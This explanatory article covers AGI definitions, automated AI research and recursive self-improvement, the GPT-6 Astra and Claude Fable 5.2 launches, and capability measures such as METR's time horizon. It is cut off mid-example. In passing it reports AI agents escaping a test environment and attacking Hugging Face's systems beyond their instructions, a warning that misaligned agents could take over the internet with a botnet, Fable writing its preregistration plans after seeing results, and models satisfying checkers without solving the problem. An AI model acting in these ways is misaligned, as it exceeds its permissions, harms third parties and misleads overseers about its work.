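# Progress toward artificial general intelligence: what new models and automated AI research show

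## What do AGI, automated AI research and recursive self-improvement mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Automated AI research means AI systems doing tasks in AI research and development, with or without human direction. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback process in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, which then speeds it up further. News coverage often conflates these terms. For example, The Indian Express wrote in November 2026 that some consider RSI a key indicator of AGI. But AGI is about how much a system can do, automated research is about using AI to build AI, and RSI is about how the pace of development changes as AI does more of that work.

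AGI has no agreed definition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces an early one to 1997. It came from work on international security and described systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2023, Google DeepMind instead proposed five levels of AGI, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". This avoids arguing over a single threshold, but it doesn't settle which level a headline about "AGI" refers to.

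### Four definitions of AGI

Four definitions give a fair idea of the range. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. (heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that put less weight on AGI.) Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave a working definition in a review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had to be precise enough for a survey in which people estimated when AGI would arrive. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), borrows the tests that psychologists use on people.

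| Source | Whom the system must match or beat | On what | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Humans, at no stated level of skill | "Most economically valuable work" | "Highly autonomous" |
| Mollick, in One Useful Thing | Most human experts | Most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale commercially, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
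| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten separate cognitive abilities | Full marks on all ten |

A system that outperformed people at 60% of paid work would do enough of it to satisfy the word "most" in OpenAI's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition says "every", so a system that could not master a single desk occupation, such as tax law, would not qualify. OpenAI's definition is harder to meet in another respect, because it counts physical work, such as that done on building sites and hospital wards, while the other three definitions leave manual skill out. Only the Forecasting Research Institute's definition takes price into account, so a system that did a lawyer's work at twenty times a lawyer's fee would not meet it.

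Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep money out of the definition of AGI, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century of statistical work on test results, and give each of ten abilities a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, four points out of ten for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the scores are useful mainly for showing how the method works. Hendrycks and colleagues also distrust the total, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new long-term memories, so they recommend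 publishing the scores for all ten abilities.

### A strong programmer that cannot finish a project

Suppose a system writes excellent code and can turn a clear specification into a working program in an afternoon, but cannot reliably run a month-long project. When left alone for four weeks, it loses track of decisions from the first week or keeps improving a component the project no longer needs. If code is its only strength, it meets none of the four definitions. The more interesting case is a system that is just as good at other short desk tasks, such as drafting contracts or checking accounts, but still fails at the month-long project.

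A system that can do short tasks but not a month-long project might meet Mollick's definition, which requires it to do most intellectual tasks, because most tasks are short. That depends on whether the project counts as one task among thousands or as the purpose of all the short ones. OpenAI's definition probably excludes the system, since someone would have to divide the project into pieces, assign them one at a time and check that they fit together. Much valuable work arguably already comes in small pieces, but if a person has to connect them, it is hard to call the system highly autonomous. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes the system if long projects make up more than a tenth of the useful tasks in any one desk occupation, and there is very likely at least one such occupation.

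Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whether the system counts as AGI depends on why it fails. If the cause is memory, the system loses up to ten points and falls short of 100%. Developers often work around weak memory by feeding the model a very long text with everything that has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides the defect and breaks down on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. If the cause is poor judgment about priorities, however, their tests might miss it. Planning is worth 1% of the score, and the sample question is a puzzle about fitting three European cities into a 14-day trip. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes psychometric definitions like this one for leaving out autonomous agency and not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough. So a system could in principle score 100%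 and still be unable to run the project.

Mollick's own trials of Fable 5.2 come close to this imaginary case. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. He also asked it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before launch, partly because the plan relied on infrastructure that did not exist. In another trial, the model wrote an economics paper with a clever research design, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every critique with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Jaggedness means that a model does well on some tasks and badly on others that people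 find no harder. These are one user's trials, without a control group, but they suggest that the problem has shifted from plain errors to poor judgment over a long piece of work. Researchers try to measure part of this with a model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete at a given success rate.

### How laboratories make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers start building one with pretraining, in which they collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge and writes fluently, but it does not yet carry out tasks reliably.

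The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when attempts can be checked quickly and clearly, for example by running a program's tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. It adds that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, which makes training on the model's own attempts even more important.

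The finished model then needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. In a coding agent, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. A long training run can take three months or more. Developers can improve the later stages faster, and can do so several times on the same underlying model.

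Research on each of these stages follows a common pattern, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For example, researchers might ask whether a model would learn more from pretraining if they removed near-duplicate pages from its text.

- Choosing the question means judging that it deserves scarce computing power more than a dozen rival ideas do.
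- Designing the experiment means writing and debugging the code that finds duplicates, and preparing two versions of the data that differ in nothing else.
- Running it means training two small models, spreading the work across many machines and watching for failures. At full scale this takes experience, since researchers sometimes have to step in while the run is under way.
- Reading the results means deciding whether the difference is real, and whether it would survive in a model thousands of times larger. Small experiments do not always predict what works at the frontier.

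In reinforcement learning, the same person would spend more time writing problems and checkers, and looking for attempts that satisfied the checker without solving the problem. Changes to a harness are easier to test, because the person can change the tools or instructions, run the tasks again and read the transcripts.

AI helps more with some parts of this work than others. Coding agents have improved most visibly at writing and debugging code. In an early result cited by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found that AI systems could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas still falls short of coming up with them. When Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote in March 2026, there was still little evidence on how well AI can monitor large training runs. They also point out that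 automation changes the job, since people may spend more of their time checking that AI systems designed and ran the experiments correctly.

### From research assistant to intelligence explosion

The idea that such work could build on itself is older than these methods. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes Good's implicit step explicit. The process has to repeat, with each system building a successor that is better at building successors.

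Between today's coding tools and Good's explosion lie several situations that discussions of "self-improving AI" tend to merge.

When **AI assists researchers**, a person chooses the question, divides up the work and judges the outcome, and AI does some of the work. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and, according to The Indian Express, found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant.

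**AI completes a research task alone** when someone hands over the whole task and gets back a finished result. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. People built the pipeline and judged the result, but nobody intervened while it ran. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that more AI participation does not by itself show a sustained cycle of improvement. A better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research.

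**Full RSI** means that AI designs and builds its successor with no human contribution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as telling a system to make a better version of itself, which it then does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that "we are not there yet". The word "self" is misleading, because people usually picture one generation of systems developing the next, though a single program could also rewrite its own code.

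In an **intelligence explosion**, the acceleration reinforces itself and continues after AI research is fully automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the term for years of progress compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter mathematical definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that literally, and treats such a curve as a model that fits for a while and then stops fitting.

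Full RSI does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues see Good's "unquestionably" as the weak point, because each further improvement may be harder to find than the last, or computing power may run short. Progress could then slow down even if AI did all the research. Whether the gains compound or fade depends on the strength of the feedback. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided over whether such an explosion is possible.

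Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for the fully autonomous case. Ord uses the term for everything from AI helping a little while people do almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes gains that quickly taper off. A claim that RSI has begun can therefore be true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's.

### Why none of this is AGI by definition

AI that assists with research is not necessarily AGI, because an assistant that speeds up programmers can be hopeless at everything else. Even AI that completes research tasks alone may not be AGI, because AI research is only one occupation and is unusually well suited to AI. The work is digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and the laboratories have plenty of data on how they do it.

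It is harder to say whether full RSI would imply AGI. Developing a frontier model takes months of planning, writing and judgment, so a system that did it alone would have overcome the failure in the worked example. That would be strong evidence of broad ability, but it would not make the system AGI by definition. The system might still be poor at understanding speech, or at some office job that the Forecasting Research Institute's "every" includes. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Recursive AI" as a separate kind of system, one that could arrive before or after AGI. Even an intelligence explosion might be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. In their models, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones keeping up.

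AGI does not imply automated AI research either. A company could have AGI and keep people in charge of its research, whether because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI first, treating RSI as a possible route from there to superintelligence. Good's argument has the same order, since his machine is already better than people at everything when it starts designing machines. This order is a guess, and Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. If they are right, a laboratory could one day run its research without people while its models were still worse than good professionals at dozens of ordinary office jobs.

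## Why do new models and automated research prompt claims about AGI?

Most claims that AGI has arrived, or soon will, are based on either the launch of a new model or reports that AI systems are doing AI research. People often treat the two as one argument because the same companies make both kinds of announcement, sometimes within days of each other.

The launch argument goes like this:

1. Some tests are hard for machines, because they call for abilities that only people have had so far.
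2. A new model passes such a test.
3. Only a system with something close to general intelligence could pass it.
4. So the model is AGI, or nearly so.

Critics mostly dispute the third premise. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and do nothing else, so a high score is evidence of general ability only if no narrower skill could have produced it. Some critics also dispute the second premise, asking whether the model passed the test by itself or with help from the software around it.

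The automation argument has a similar shape:

1. AI systems already do a good part of the work of AI research.
2. That work will soon produce better AI, which will do still more of the research.
3. The improvement will carry over to most other intellectual work.
4. So AGI is near.

Few people deny the first premise, though they disagree about how much of the research AI does. Critics most often dispute the second, because progress would hardly speed up if AI systems did many research tasks but the slowest steps still depended on people or scarce computing power. The third premise is also open to doubt, since a model could become excellent at AI research and remain mediocre at other work, such as tax law.

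### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His other remarks were vaguer. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) cites a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that Astra, the model before it or the model after it might be the one to cross most people's threshold for AGI.

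Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the term only days earlier. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term". The podcast was probably Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, which lists reaching AGI among its topics. Hermes is a blogger reporting second-hand, but the quotes fit Altman's earlier statements. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) noted that he stopped finding the term useful within months of suggesting that AGI was imminent. He still used it at a preview for customers, where, Axios (2026) reported, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". The two executives seem to have disagreed much more about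 the word than about the model.

Neither tied the claim to a particular definition, and OpenAI's evidence was mostly test scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks). It also describes a result closer to Altman's idea of invention. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that limit to 186.

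Other results in the same announcement support the claim less well. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, 57.2% to 65.0%. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, is missing. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying safety document gave a score for it. GDPval is the OpenAI test closest to the definition of AGI in the company's charter, so OpenAI welcomed the AGI era without publishing the most relevant result. The omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly.

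### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 got the most attention. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The test also counts actions, and the human baseline for each level is the median number taken by the people who finished it.

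ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The scores below are for different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

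| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. Astra at no effort with the adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without it, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the Standard harness, Astra apparently lost many points because it didn't keep track of its own work, and fewer because it didn't understand the games.

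There are sensible reasons for both harnesses. OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It says the settings match real-world use and do not target this test. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

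Neither rationale supports the comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW, which also printed the comparison, admits that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On the same harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher. The two settings can't explain all of Astra's result either. If they tripled Sol's score, it would reach only about 23%.

A more elaborate harness may raise scores more. Strands Agents, a project that makes an open-source harness, reported that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness; the model scores 30.16% without it. The project was testing its own product, but if the result holds up, anyone who calls Astra AGI because it scored 99.9% would have to say the same of Opus 5.

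ARC Prize praised Astra warmly but did not call it AGI. It reported that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world does not. ARC Prize therefore accepts the launch argument's claim that Astra passed, but denies that only a general intelligence could have done so.

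### Marcus's and LeCun's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this kind of inference long before Astra. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but can fail badly on others. He wanted engineers to combine them with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules, as ordinary computer programs do. If he is right, a high score may show only that the test resembled the training data.

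The recordings of Astra's games are probably the best evidence against the idea that such models only repeat familiar patterns. ARC Prize designed the games to be unfamiliar, and found that Astra wrote down their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. In a separate trial that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. Marcus's supporters could answer that a neural network writing explicit rules is the combination he recommended. That would vindicate his view of how to build capable AI, but weaken the case that today's systems lack that combination.

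Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, instead thinks that text carries too little of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict how the world changes and plan with the resulting world model. On this view, a language model could pass any number of written tests and still be the wrong approach to AGI.

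Brockman disagrees. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go, and that they would reach AGI. That is a prediction from a company that has bet on text models. Astra's performance in the games is better evidence, since it built working models of them, but an abstract game is much simpler than a kitchen. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since physical understanding matters much more for a robot than for a system that only has to do desk work.

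In Stratechery, its author Ben Thompson suggested to Brockman that real AGI might have to keep learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether memories are stored in the model or in a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts as people expect. The ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support his view, because software that preserved Astra's reasoning removed nearly all of its failures. But the games are short, so the scores don't show whether such workarounds would work on longer jobs, which Hendrycks and colleagues doubt.

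### What Mollick asked of Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, raised the question again. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with a score of 65. Mollick, who had access before the launch, gave it long, open-ended tasks with no answer key. Besides the keyboard games, the business and the economics paper, he asked it to create a fun version of the poet W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course, which had 6,000 pages of reading.

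The model built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated the poems with his published remarks. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also explained lines of poetry without reference to what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed in minutes. In One Useful Thing, he wonders whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

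The business trial similarly showed that the model could plan a business but left open whether it could run one. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the trial because he feared that Fable would take customers' money and give them a poor product.

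The economics paper estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, without a matching rise in later business activity. Mollick had asked the model to preregister the study, which means publicly fixing the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. One Useful Thing reports that the model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results were in, a more serious flaw than the paper's length. No human has fully checked the findings.

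Mollick settled on the term "Jagged AGI" because of lapses like these in otherwise expert work. Most of them would not show up on a test with an answer key, which is another reason to doubt that passing such tests requires general intelligence.

### From a "research intern" to AGI

Astra's launch also added to the automation argument. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said, according to Siegler, that Astra was the company's first release in which earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training. Siegler thought this could matter far more than any declaration of AGI if it continued and accelerated.

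Three days later, on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. That supports the first premise of the automation argument. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, already leans towards the second, which shows how quickly such news turns into a story about the future. But the article reports that AI agents rarely did high-level planning, and that OpenAI said hard-to-automate tasks and the supply of computing power could slow progress. These are also the critics' main objections to the second premise. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but reaching the easier goal on time is only weak evidence that it will reach this harder one.

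In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported his two reasons: recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic", and in July OpenAI's agents attacked systems they had not been told to attack.

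Amodei used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Anthropic had before. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes clear that he did not mean a fully autonomous process. His other reason was the July incident, in which, as Fried reported, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Outlook India article wrongly describes the incident as part of a joint project between the two companies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* wrongly calls it an experiment by them. These errors matter because Amodei's concern was about agents exceeding their instructions.

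He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This danger does not depend on AGI being near, because the swarm would need to be very good at hacking but could be very bad at most other work.

People drew different lessons from the essay. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised, as Anthropic had, to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." The mathematician Olle Häggström saw the danger as a reason to stop altogether. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed principles for legislation and announced that, as a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Häggström (2026) responded with sharper criticism in *Dario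 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei and Häggström disagree about the remedy, but both assume that automated research will accelerate itself. Others doubt this and want to see evidence. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* covered the sceptical response to an earlier warning from the company.

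### Who gains from the claims?

Both companies had money at stake, and a company that warns its models are dangerously capable is also claiming that they are very capable. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a public offering. By the time he published the second, it was a listed company. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, citing Reuters, that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

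Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, Tech Trenches explains, its revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it reached AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 whether or not it reached AGI. This removed one financial motive for declaring AGI, but it also meant that doing so would no longer have consequences under the contract. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had every reason to use it as one.

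A company's interest in publicity doesn't make its claims false, since OpenAI would have wanted to publicise a real breakthrough just as much as an exaggerated one. Both companies have also accepted delays. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the July incident, and Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman told Fortune that he would be willing to make decisions "extremely against" his investors' financial interest. Critics can have interests too, and LeCun has founded a company to pursue the approach he recommends.

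A company's commercial interest in a claim matters most when outsiders cannot check it. ARC Prize tested Astra itself, so the scores do not depend on OpenAI's honesty. Brockman's personal belief that AGI has arrived and Amodei's statement that recursive self-improvement is starting at Anthropic deserve less weight until outsiders can examine the evidence.

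## How is the general capability of a model measured, and where do the measures fail?

Trials like Mollick's show what one model did for one user, and they are hard to compare from year to year. To compare models over time, people mostly rely on three numbers. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Log-perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed as a shared measure in November 2026, is a model's average error in predicting text. The three don't always move together. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, the time horizon grew about ninetyfold while log-perplexity hardly changed.

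### METR's time horizon

METR first times human testers on a set of self-contained tasks, nearly all in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. If nobody succeeds at a task, METR estimates its length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores their output.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from almost certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

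P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β describes how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values:

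| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR skips some releases because its capacity is limited, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates.

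The hours in the table measure how long the tasks take humans. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes, or fail at it after a day.

METR rebuilt its measure in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the scores of 14 of the 33 models that had one. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. When METR combined them with its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the long-run doubling time was 196 days, or about seven months, exactly as before.

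### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original set of tasks, the December 2025 curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a task length of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Newer models do much better, so these figures only illustrate the method.

1. 289 minutes is 10.7 times 27 minutes, which is 3.42 doublings.
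2. At 50% success the odds are 1 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm is 1.39.
3. The slope β is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.
4. An 8-hour task (480 minutes) is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes. The log-odds of success are −0.41 × 0.73, or about −0.30, which corresponds to a 43% chance.

The model's chance of success falls only from 50% at its horizon to 43% on a task three hours longer. On a one-hour task, the same curve gives about 72%. Success declines gradually with task length, so the model fails some tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some longer ones.

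The gentle slope also makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in success rate. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would have doubled. The upper end of METR's margin of error was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. On the new tasks in January, the central estimate for the same model rose from 289 to 320 minutes.

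Reliability is another problem. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that results at a 50% pass mark don't show whether a model is dependable, and asked for results at 95% or 99%. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 95% gives a horizon of just under two minutes. The true figure could be quite different because the curve is extended so far, but his point about the pass mark is sound. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough when its work is easy to check, but the much shorter 95% horizon is the relevant one when the work can't be checked or a failure would be unacceptable.

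Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, noticed that the apparent trend can depend on the pass mark. Opus 4.6 seemed to rise well above the earlier trend line at 50% but stayed close to it at 80%. Some commenters suspected noise in the 50% figures, and at least one METR researcher had said publicly that other recent estimates had the same problem.

### How good are the human times?

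METR treats the length of each task as known, although it may be based on a few people's times or an educated guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, which widened the margins of error by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the average time of successful attempts suggests. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

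The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Some errors that distort the horizons can leave the doubling time unchanged, because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as ordinary programmers, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two would stay the same. An error that varies with task length would affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger testers may have done the harder tasks. Their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for most people, and METR would then have underestimated how fast the horizon is growing. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

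Witkin is much more critical in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that the human testers were a very small sample drawn from the researchers' own circle, and that the tasks are unlike real work. METR had already acknowledged the second problem. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves working with or against other agents, and few require using a scarce resource sparingly or carry severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His criticism is fair if readers take "12 hours" to mean a day and a half of office work, but it is too harsh on comparisons between models, which all attempt the same tasks.

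METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

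GPT-4 and o1 are near opposite ends of that flat stretch, at 4 and 40 minutes. Some of the tenfold growth between them may have required only a modest gain in ability. The later growth, from 40 minutes to several hours, is harder to explain this way.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI built the ECI because a single benchmark is informative only for a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one if both score 100%. Models now move quickly through the range between those scores.

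Their solution resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D. The expected score depends on the difference between them:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of a that best fit all the published scores at once.

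This lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a is 0.1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one.

- An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
- A middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 20 points above the old model. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which must therefore be 10 points above the middle model.
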